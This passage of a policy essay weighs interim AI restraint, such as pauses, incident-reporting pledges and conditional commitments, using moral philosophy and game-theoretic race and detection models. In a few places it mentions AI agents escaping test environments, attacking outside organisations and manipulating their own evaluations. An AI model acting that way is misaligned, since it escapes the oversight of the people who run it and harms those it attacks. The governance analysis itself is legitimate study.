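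### When a partial pause is worse than none

Achieving some features of the best arrangement is not always better than achieving none. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956 with their theory of the second best, which concerns markets that cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome. In such a market, meeting the remaining conditions may make the outcome worse.

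For example, suppose a factory makes paint at a cost of £2 a tin, and the waste from each tin does £3 of damage to a river. Ten people would each buy one tin. The keenest would pay up to £11, the next £10, and so on down to £2. In the best arrangement, competition keeps the price down to the production cost and a pollution charge adds £3, so a tin sells for £5. Seven people buy one. The paint is worth £56 to them in total, and after £14 of production costs and £21 of damage, society gains £21.

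Now suppose the factory has a monopoly and the government cannot charge for pollution. The owner makes the most profit by selling five tins at £7. Society gains £20, almost as much as in the best arrangement, because the monopolist's high price happens to hold down pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly, it meets one of the two conditions of the best arrangement, but the price falls to £2, all ten people buy paint, and society's gain drops to £15.

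A pause that only the most careful developers keep could increase the overall risk. Suppose two developers are equally likely to be the first to build a very dangerous system. The careful one would have a 2% chance of losing control of it and the careless one a 10% chance, so the overall risk is 6% if both keep racing. If both paused and used the time to halve their own risks, it would fall to 3%. But if only the careful developer paused, the careless one would build the system first, and the risk would rise to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a partial pause could be worse than no pause, even when a full pause would be best.

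The example leaves out ways a partial pause could help. The careless developer may depend on copying the careful one's methods, in which case it would slow down too. It may be cutting corners only because a rival is close behind. And a delay might give outsiders time to prepare defences. To justify the pause in this example, its supporters would have to show that effects like these would bring the careless developer's risk below 6%.

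Nearly every developer and government considers itself more careful than its rivals. If each of them reasons that it must stay ahead so that a less careful rival does not lead, they will all keep racing, including the ones that are wrong about themselves. An official should therefore ask for evidence of greater care that a rival would accept, such as the results of outside audits, before accepting this argument as a reason not to pause. Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that supporters of partial restraint cannot simply assume that it will help, but it gives no general reason to prefer doing nothing.

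### What a state owes when others do not do their share

Even a policy that would work raises a question of fairness if other states refuse to join. Valentini takes three broad answers from the philosopher David Miller: do exactly your fair share, do more, or do less. Valentini tests them on imaginary citizens of an unjust society and concludes that none is right in every case.

What people should do when others don't do their share may depend on the case, as three hypothetical examples show. Sandra is wealthy and gives away her share of what would end poverty if all the wealthy gave theirs. The others don't, so her money helps only a handful of people. Many would say that she should give far more, since she could do so at little cost to herself. Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform, which is his fair share. The campaign needs more campaigners, so it is not clear that he has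 to put in ten hours because others put in none. Jason could protest against the unjust imprisonment of an activist, but nobody else will come and protesting alone would only earn him hostility, so it is doubtful that he has to protest at all. Valentini tentatively concludes that people should do what is reasonably within their power, which depends heavily on whether acting alone achieves anything.

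Interim commitments on AI include all three kinds. A rich state that pays for safety research is like Sandra, because each grant does some good whether or not others contribute. A state that lobbies for a treaty is more like Hugh. A middle-sized state that halts its one frontier developer while the rest of the world continues development may be in Jason's position.

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that beneficence, the duty to help others, is a joint project. People who do their part have no duty to take up the slack for others by sacrificing more than they would have to if everyone complied. If ten states should each pay £10 million towards a shared testing centre and four refuse, the other six still owe £10 million each, even if the centre then has to open with fewer staff.

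A state that pauses alone loses more than it would in a general pause, because it falls behind the states that continue. If Murphy's limit applies to states as it does to people, a state need not bear that additional loss, but it still owes something up to the limit. A state that would have accepted a certain sacrifice under a general pause could make a similar one by reporting incidents or developing inspection methods, neither of which requires a rival to stop first.

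Critics reply with rescue cases. In one, two children are drowning and two adults are standing by, each able to save both children easily. If one adult walks away after the other has pulled out the first child, the remaining adult surely has to go back for the second. Doing all the work is unfair to that adult, but the one who left is to blame, and the child should not suffer for it. This reply is hard to resist when the stakes are high and the extra burden is small. It weakens as the burden grows, and a state that gave up a large economic or military advantage would be sacrificing far more than an adult who makes a second easy rescue.

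The limit also applies only to duties to help. A factory owner may not poison a river because the factories upstream do so. If a government allows a company on its territory to build something that could escape and harm people abroad, restraining that company is hard to describe as charity towards foreigners. So states with frontier developers can appeal to fair shares much less readily than states without any. States with developers can still argue that stopping would not reduce the danger, because someone else would build the same system. But that claim about effectiveness needs evidence, and the unfairness of other states' behaviour does not support it.

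### Going first without enforcement

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the classic reason for refusing to go first. He argued that where no common power can punish a breach, the party that performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition and greed. Someone who keeps every promise where nobody else does becomes prey to the others. States have no common power above them, so a government might conclude that it owes other states nothing until a verifiable regime exists.

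Hobbes's argument supports a narrower excuse. He thought a fear could cancel an agreement only if it was reasonable and arose from something that happened after the agreement. A danger that did not stop someone from promising should not stop them from performing. So a state that signs a reporting pledge knowing that nobody can enforce it cannot later cite the lack of enforcement as its reason for not reporting. It would need a new reason, such as proof that another signatory had concealed an incident. Hobbes also argued that it is reasonable to perform once the other side has done so, and that people should be willing to give up some of their liberty "when others are so too", which is close to what diplomats would now call a conditional commitment.

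Hobbes also noticed that states without a common ruler suffer less than individuals do, because each sovereign can still protect its subjects' work. A state can usually survive another state's broken promise, but how much it risks by going first depends on the promise. A government that reports an accident risks embarrassment and perhaps reveals something about its models, while one that stops its developers for a year might lose a lead it could never recover. Hobbes's argument can therefore excuse a government for not pausing first, but it is a poor excuse for not reporting first. Whether going first would also be good strategy depends on how rivals are likely to respond.

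### Terms set by a few states

Suppose the United States, China and a few others agreed on limits. They could restrain their own developers without anyone else's permission. But they could also set terms for other countries, for instance by refusing to sell advanced chips to any country that did not adopt the same limits. Most of the world's people would then live under rules that their governments had no part in making.

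Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that an institution can be legitimate, meaning that it has the right to make rules and that others have reason to support them, without being fully just. If people refused to support any institution until it was just, they would lose the institutions through which they could make the world more just. They do set minimum requirements, however. The institution must not take part in serious injustices such as violations of basic human rights, must provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and must do roughly what it claims to do. Democratic states should continue to consent to it, and outsiders should have enough information to challenge both its conduct and its aims.

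A chip embargo in support of a compute cap would struggle to meet several of these requirements. Its founders could plausibly claim that it offers protection from systems that cross borders, a benefit nobody could obtain alone. They would find it harder to show that they were doing what they claimed, since outsiders would suspect that the cap was meant to protect the founders' lead. They could partly ease this suspicion by applying the cap to themselves first and publishing evidence that they were complying. They would also need a procedure for other states to join, object and propose changes.

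In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argues that global institutions will probably begin as unjust arrangements that suit the most powerful states, and that demands for legitimacy will grow once those institutions exist. He writes: "The path from anarchy to justice must go through injustice". If he is right, countries left out of a first agreement between Washington and Beijing might still have reason to welcome it. But this is a prediction about how institutions develop, and plenty of unjust institutions have stayed unjust. To rely on it, an official would want the agreement to include something that helps outsiders change it, such as a fixed date for renegotiation with new members.

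A small group may also appeal to hypothetical consent by claiming that everyone would agree if they understood the danger. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) distinguishes this from explicit consent and from tacit consent, which people give by going along with an arrangement. The paper compares the governance of AI with the theories of five philosophers, from Hobbes to Robert Nozick, and finds deficits in areas including accountability, participation and freedom from coercion. It is about the use of AI in public life, but its distinction between kinds of consent is also useful for treaties. Hypothetical consent should count for most in an emergency lasting days, when there is no time to ask, and for very little in an arrangement meant to last for years, when the group can easily ask excluded governments whether they agree.

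### How an interim step can backfire

A commitment may be fair to everyone and still leave the world in a worse position later. Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), pictures possible societies as points in a mountain range, with more just ones higher up. Reformers who always step uphill may end up on a minor summit, where every route to a higher one first goes down. A limit on training compute could lead to such a summit. It would give developers a strong reason to find methods that need less compute. If they succeeded, the limit would no longer restrain them, and inspectors who had learned to look for enormous data centres would have less to find.

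But Gaus was just as doubtful that anyone can map the distant summits, so the warning is not a reason for a government to pass up a clear improvement for the sake of a remote ideal. It better supports steps that states can undo and learn from. A two-year trial of a compute limit, with a study of how training methods change in response, would be safer than a permanent limit. However, a developer who expects the limit to lapse may stockpile chips and wait.

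False reassurance is a more immediate danger. A government that has signed a commitment can tell voters that it is dealing with the problem, and pressure for stronger measures may fade. The risk is especially high with promises of testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes model evaluation as an immature science. Small changes in a test's wording can significantly alter the results, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

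A certificate that carries no real assurance may be worse than none if it leads a hospital or a ministry to rely on a model it would otherwise have watched closely. But without the tests, governments would know even less and might be no more cautious. They can reduce the risk by wording the commitment so that it does not imply more safety than it provides. A report that "the model did not help our testers to plan an attack" is less likely to mislead than a pass mark. Scholefield and colleagues also mention a proposal to put the burden of proof on developers by requiring positive evidence of safety, which would make it harder to treat the absence of bad results as good news.

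Delay can also lead to deaths. If a pause holds back for one year a medicine that would save 50,000 lives annually, 50,000 people will die who would have lived. A supporter of the pause might reply that a catastrophe could kill all eight billion people alive, so if the pause lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than one in 160,000, it saves more lives in expectation than are lost to the delay.

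That calculation would justify almost any pause, including a useless one, because nobody can estimate the effect of a pause to within one part in 160,000. A pause could even raise the risk, as the case of the careless developer shows. Supporters therefore need an independent reason to believe that the pause reduces danger before they multiply its estimated effect by eight billion. They should also look for ways to reduce the loss caused by delay. A pause on training more powerful general-purpose models could leave researchers free to use existing models to look for medicines, which would reduce that loss and make the pause easier to justify to the people waiting.

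Finally, a commitment may freeze present advantages. The states with the best models when a pause begins would keep them, while others would have promised not to catch up. Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would go further and reserve development above a certain compute threshold for a single international laboratory, which would put whoever controlled it in an extraordinary position. The effect depends a good deal on the type of limit. A ban on all new frontier models would preserve the existing ranking. A ceiling on training compute at the level of the best current models would let countries that are behind keep building until they reached it. For countries with no prospect of building such models, it would matter more whether the agreement gave them access to the benefits and a say in when it ended.

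### A pledge and a pause put to the test

An official can use Rawls's conditions as a working test if they make each one a little more specific. To judge whether a commitment is morally permissible, the official should identify who would bear its burdens, whether those people had a say and whether it requires more of anyone than they owe. To judge whether it is politically possible, the official should name the states whose participation is necessary and say what would lead each to accept. To judge whether it would be effective, the official should compare it with what would happen without it, as Sen would want, and with the lasting regimes it might help or obstruct, as Simmons would. In both comparisons, the official should assume the likely level of compliance rather than the level the text requires.

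The first example is a transparency pledge among the six states that signed the Paris declaration. Each state promises to tell the others within three days of learning that an AI agent run from its territory has attacked an outside organisation. Each also publishes a yearly count of such incidents, including the number whose details it has withheld.

The pledge has few drawbacks beyond some embarrassment for companies and the risk of revealing a weakness before its owner has repaired it. The states can deal with that risk by sharing technical details in confidence. The pledge is politically possible because the six have already accepted a more general promise to publish findings. It would also not have to achieve much to improve on the present situation. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, frontier companies have no standard protocols for reporting serious incidents,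 and problems often stay hidden until they become public scandals.

The pledge would also do some good even with few participants. If Britain had belonged to such a group in July, the other members would have heard by the end of the month about the attacks that the AI Security Institute discovered on 28 July, and could have checked their own test environments. Each additional member would add more warnings. The main threat to the pledge is that governments may conceal incidents. A government that reports none may have had none or may be hiding them, so the six should not present a low count as proof of safety.

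Now suppose the same six states promise a one-year pause on training any model more powerful than the best current ones. France would have to restrain Mistral AI, but work in California and Beijing would continue. The six would give up some income and expertise, and the frontier would advance at about the same speed. They would be in the position of Jason, protesting alone. Some might still want to set an example, and they would be free to do so, but they could not honestly tell their citizens that the pause was making them much safer.

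The judgment changes if the pause takes effect only once the United States and China have joined. Nearly all the leading developers would then stop together, so no careless rival among them could take the lead, and no participant would be doing much more than its share. The benefits of AI would still be delayed, but the pause would have a real chance of reducing the danger. This version fails on political possibility instead, since neither country had offered any limit by December 2026.

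| Condition | Reporting pledge by six states | Pause by the same six | Pause that starts only if the US and China join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally permissible | Yes, if technical details stay confidential | Doubtful, since it has real costs and little benefit | Yes, if it is short and leaves existing uses alone |
| Politically possible | Yes | Unlikely, though within their power | Not at the end of 2026 |
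| Likely to be effective | Modestly, even with few members | No | Possibly, if the parties can detect cheating |

The larger pause would also be difficult to verify. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal for halting the development of superintelligence, acknowledges that the treaty's stability would depend on verifying every party's compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute. Both may be right, if auditors can examine a company that cooperates but cannot find a project that a government is determined to hide. In that case, a pause between rivals would depend partly on trust and intelligence reports, and the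 parties would have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate.

A reporting pledge is justified on present evidence even if most states stay out, but a pause is hard to justify without the states that lead in AI. The six governments could still offer the conditional pause now, since the offer would not bind them until the others accepted. In the meantime, they could fund research into verification, which would make the pause more likely to be effective and might eventually make it politically possible by reducing the fear of cheating.

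## Deciding whether to act alone, conditionally or together

A conditional pause protects a state from stopping while its rivals continue, but a government can also attempt restraint in other ways. It can slow down first and hope that others follow, take small steps that a rival can reciprocate, or form a coalition with friendly states that leaves some rivals outside. The best choice depends largely on what the rival wants and how it would act if it thought nobody was monitoring it.

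### Two pictures of an AI race

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others to stay has no reason to leave, while one who doubts them will go after the hare.

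The table gives invented payoffs for an AI race. The stag hunt column starts from the same numbers as the prisoner's dilemma, but assumes that if either side races, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

| What happens | Payoff to the state in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the state in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| The state races and its rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
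| Both race | 1 | 0.6 |
| The state holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the state should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. In the stag hunt, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 37.5% chance that the rival will too. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster reaches 20%, because 80% of 5 is 4. If winning were worth 10 instead of 5, this would happen only at 60%. Two governments that agree about the danger can therefore still be playing different games if one values winning more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

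### How far a disaster would hurt the winner

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for whether two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Each country chooses a careful or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to reach AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful one still has a chance x of arriving first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from the added danger. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game much like the stag hunt if it is smaller.

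Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is 30, each has a reason to hold back as long as the other does. A mutual race remains stable even then, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless project brings the full cost, so a country that joins a race adds no danger. In practice, two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one, which would weaken the case for joining in.

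Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt). They accept the usual assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But they argue that these assumptions also make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

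*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches a similar view by changing two payoffs in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. It lowers the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because the winner may be unable to dominate the loser. A country that is behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it, and a small lead in AI may not bring military superiority.

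They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their numbers, a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. A stronger case against racing needs to account for the possibility, which they mention but leave out of their numbers, that human extinction is much worse than a rival's victory.

Some governments may be in neither game, because they would not want a pause even if everyone kept it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely, but only 1 each if both develop safely. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 each. Two unsafe players can expect 68 each, reduced by the chance that accumulated risk wipes out their gains. Both do better by developing safely only if that chance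 is above about 13%. A government that thinks the danger is below its own version of this threshold might be persuaded to pause by better evidence of danger, but not by better inspection.

The two governments also need to fear roughly the same thing. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Kevin Allison, writing in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), doubts that the United States and China do, arguing that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. Emily Otto, another contributor, sees a shared interest in keeping AI under control, since either country would try frantically to stop self-improving AI that had gone wrong.

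### Why racers cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

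A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The teams settle at an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues derive other formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses all three formulas with μ set at 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

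| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and having more teams usually does too. Surprisingly, information also raises the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. A team with no information has less reason to take that risk.

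The model is a limited guide to transparency promises, because its teams share information only about capability and choose their precautions once, with no chance to make an agreement or respond to what they learn. A report that an agent escaped from a test gives a rival a useful warning, whereas a table of who leads on military tasks might mainly increase competitive pressure. States that exchange information should therefore begin with incidents and safety methods, unless they need to know about capability to check an agreed limit.

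### How good detection has to be

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back and one of them considers cheating. Mutual restraint gives it R, cheating unseen gives it T, and a mutual race gives it P. Let q be the chance that the other state catches the cheating in time and responds by racing. On average, the cheater then gets (1 − q)T + qP. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

R ≥ (1 − q)T + qP, which means q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

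If R is 4, P is 1 and T is 5, the chance of detection must be at least 1/4, or 25%. If T is 10, it must be at least 6/9, or about 67%. The same inspectors may therefore be good enough for one promise but not another. A state gains little by hiding a minor accident, but might gain a great deal by hiding a training run that could win the race.

"In time" means before the end of the breakout time, the time a party that leaves an agreement would need to gain an advantage the others could not counter. A satellite photograph of a secret data centre would be too late if it arrived after that. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblowers and national intelligence as unclear, so governments cannot yet estimate q reliably.

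Detecting cheating is less critical when everyone shares the danger. The next table assumes that cheating and open racing carry the same chance of a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

| Chance of disaster | Detection needed if T = 5 | Detection needed if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 14% | 62% |
| 20% | None | 56% |
| 40% | None | 37% |
| 60% | None | None |

But the cheater has to believe its own project is dangerous. Suppose it thinks its own careful scientists would run a secret project safely, and that only an open race carries the 40% risk. Then T stays at 10 while P falls to 0.6, and the necessary chance of detection is still about 64%. So scientists who persuade a government that its own project could escape control may do more for an agreement than diplomats who warn it about a race.

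The formula also assumes that the honest state would respond by racing. If a race could kill everyone, that state might prefer to negotiate, and a cheater that expected this would have less to fear. The parties could instead agree on a response they would be more willing to carry out, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

False alarms make mutual restraint less valuable. If there is a 10% chance that a mistaken accusation will lead two honest states to race, mutual restraint is worth 3.7 instead of 4. The required chance of detection then rises from 25% to about 33% when T is 5, and from 67% to 70% when T is 10. More sensitive monitoring can therefore weaken an agreement if it produces many false alarms.

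The calculation leaves out the fear that the other side is already cheating, which can make an honest state race even when detection is good. It also treats the choice as a one-time decision, although over many years mutual restraint can bring repeated benefits that a cheater would lose. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI would end this repeated interaction, so the threat of future punishment weakens as AGI approaches. An agreement that works while AGI seems ten years away may therefore fail when it seems one year away.

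### What changes when rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the more advanced company gets ahead of it, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because each gains by racing. If it is intermediate, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable, so the same two companies could settle into either. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

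Fudenberg and Koh then let each company hide its progress for a fixed period before release. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if that period is short enough, because a longer one lets a cheater build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At high enough risk, pacing can survive however long the period is. Transparency about capability helps in this model because a company that sees its rival speed up can respond, contrary to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. States can also revise their plans as they learn, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is probably the better guide to an agreement on this point.

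Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But unlike the companies in the model, states care about citizens' lives as well as profits, which favours restraint, and may also fear domination by a rival, which favours racing.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models two companies that cannot start again once they stop. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will stop. A state may therefore find it easier to offer a reversible pause.

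### Slowing down alone

A state can restrain itself at once, without a treaty. Otto wants the United States to lead by example and forbid its AI companies from fully automating their research and development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state's restraint can change what its rival does, because a country that races may convince others that they have to race too. They wrote in 2025 that no true race to AGI had yet begun. That claim was harder to defend by late 2026, but their argument that restraint can influence a rival doesn't depend on it.

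The leading country is best placed to go first. *America First*, a newsletter article, raises the possibility of a unilateral US slowdown, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. If the US lead were six months, a one-month delay would still leave it ahead. The lead might shrink by less than a month if rivals make progress partly by copying American models, since they would have less to copy. A state can also take some steps that hardly slow it, such as protecting its models from theft.

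Unilateral restraint fails if the rival only uses the time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows down until its competitor draws level. If the competitor then agrees to a safe pace, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If it keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. That loss is small, but a government that feared military defeat would estimate a much larger one. A state behind the frontier risks little by stopping, but it is also unlikely to influence other states much by doing so.

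### Small steps that invite an answer

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for Cold War nuclear rivals to avoid both surrender and an arms race. A state announces a small conciliatory step in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to reciprocate, without requiring a promise first. The step must be clear enough for the rival to check and must not weaken the state's ability to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it does not, the state continues with small steps for a while, but resists firmly if the rival tries to exploit them.

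The United States might first publish a method for testing whether AI agents can escape from a secure environment. A month later, it could invite Chinese scientists to watch such a test. If China offered something similar, the United States could delay one large training run for 30 days and let observers confirm that the chips were doing other work. It would keep the chips and staff it needed to resume.

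This approach suits rivals who might want restraint but do not believe that the other side does. Each step gives them evidence of the other's intentions and requires only a small concession. It works less well in a true prisoner's dilemma, where a rival may accept every concession and keep racing. The steps may also be too slow. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, the United States and China had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue when they agreed to start one in May 2026. Even companies in the same country find reciprocity difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier in the year.

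### Promises that wait for others

In a stag hunt, a conditional commitment removes the main reason to hesitate, since no state has to hold back alone. A government that says "we will stop if you do" also reveals what it would accept, and makes it harder for the other government to claim that restraint is impossible. In a prisoner's dilemma, the condition gets states to begin restraint together but does not stop them from cheating afterwards, so the agreement still needs a way to detect violations.

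If a commitment takes effect only once particular named states join, each of them has a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and some never have. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead required 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, so it could take effect without the United States. An AI agreement could similarly take effect once its members together hold a certain share of the world's advanced chips. But a share high enough to cover most frontier development would in practice give the United States a veto, and a lower share might let the agreement start without a major rival.

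States may also wait for one another indefinitely, or set conditions that they know nobody will meet. Insincere conditions would be easier to spot if states faced a deadline for joining or promised to do something smaller in the meantime, such as sharing safety research.

Some analysts think Washington and Beijing should not discuss conditional limits yet. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that talks between the two should aim for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this would treat the talks like arms control. According to the news site PYMNTS, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that regular communication and exchanges about testing would build trust more realistically than reciprocal concessions. That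 may well be the best way to begin, but the two governments could exchange testing methods for years without learning whether either would accept a limit, so they would eventually have to ask each other.

### A coalition that leaves rivals outside

A group of willing states can act without waiting for the most reluctant state. Its members can share the cost of safety research, recognise each other's tests and refuse market access to models that fail them. If they merge their projects, they also reduce the number of competitors. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all teams' capabilities are known and enmity is 0.5, going from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 45% to 23%. But if the merger makes the two remaining teams bitter enemies, with enmity at 1, the risk is 42%, almost as high as with five teams.

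China may well see a Western coalition as hostile. A column in Jewish World Review argues that the challenge now is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back, rather than to convince them that the risks are serious. A coalition that combined safety rules with stricter chip controls would tend to confirm their suspicion. It could reduce that suspicion by publishing its rules and admitting any state that followed them, including China.

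The coalition also can't rely on keeping the outsider behind. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington cannot indefinitely prevent China from acquiring more computing power, and should cooperate with it on risk while continuing to compete. If the coalition slows down and the outsider does not, the outsider may eventually lead with fewer precautions. The coalition would still keep shared testing and incident reporting in that case, but it might abandon a long pause.

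### What threshold experiments suggest about red lines

Several proposals would have states act when AI crosses a red line, a level of capability or behaviour they agree to treat as unacceptable. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people respond to such thresholds in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 people into groups of ten. Each person could contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a catastrophe. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Each chip contributed returned €0.05 to every member. If the group contributed too few, everyone lost money. Members could announce targets and pledges beforehand, but these were not binding.

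In one version, the groups knew that they needed 150 chips and that failure would cost each person €15. If everyone gave 15 chips, each paid €6. A member who expected the others to do this had good reason to do the same, because holding back would save €6 but lose €15. The game was therefore a stag hunt, and most groups reached the threshold. Uncertainty about whether the loss would be as low as €10 or as high as €20 made little difference.

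Cooperation collapsed when the groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Including the €0.05 return, a chip was worth €0.20 to the person who gave it and €2 to the group, but it could cost that person €1. Everyone was better off if all contributed, but each person did better by leaving it to the others, so uncertainty turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. People still proposed ambitious targets, but they contributed far too little to meet them.

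In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip earns back its cost only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. A modest improvement in knowledge may change nothing unless it brings the uncertainty below a critical level.

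Nobody knows at what capability AI would escape human control, so fear of that threshold alone may not keep states away from it. States can agree on a precise limit of their own, such as a number of FLOP, but this doesn't recreate the favourable version of the experiment, because a developer that exceeds the limit by 1% knows it will probably not cause a disaster. The other parties therefore have to deter violations themselves, which again requires detecting and responding to them.

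The comparison has limits. The participants were playing for a few euros, and each knew what the group was trying to achieve. In AI, one reckless developer might cause a catastrophe however much the others contribute, so if anything the experiments make agreements that leave someone out look more effective than they would be.

### Whether a pact needs trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. In Wagman's view, the countries need not agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither gains from losing control of AI or from AI-enabled biological attacks. Wagman proposes that they negotiate "when to brake" rather than a permanent limit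 on the pace of AI development.

Under this plan, the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If dangerous capabilities were approaching faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks it is enough to make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so serious, that compliance is rational. The detection formula expresses this condition.

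Warning signs address part of the problem that Barrett and Dannenberg found, because states can use them to decide when to act without knowing exactly where disaster begins. But the signs would have to be precise. If one government thinks AI does 40% of its research and the other thinks 70%, they will disagree about whether the brake applies. The Financial Action Task Force can pressure a country by publicly listing it as a financial risk, but that threat would carry less weight against the two largest economies in the world.

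Opponents reply that any slowdown would hand the lead to China. Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, says "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," and thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. On this view, T in the formula is enormous and q is close to zero, so no promise of restraint can hold. Past dealings give the argument some support. Elly Rostoum, writing with Lewis and colleagues, recalls that the United States and China agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, and says that any force the deal had is now mostly gone.

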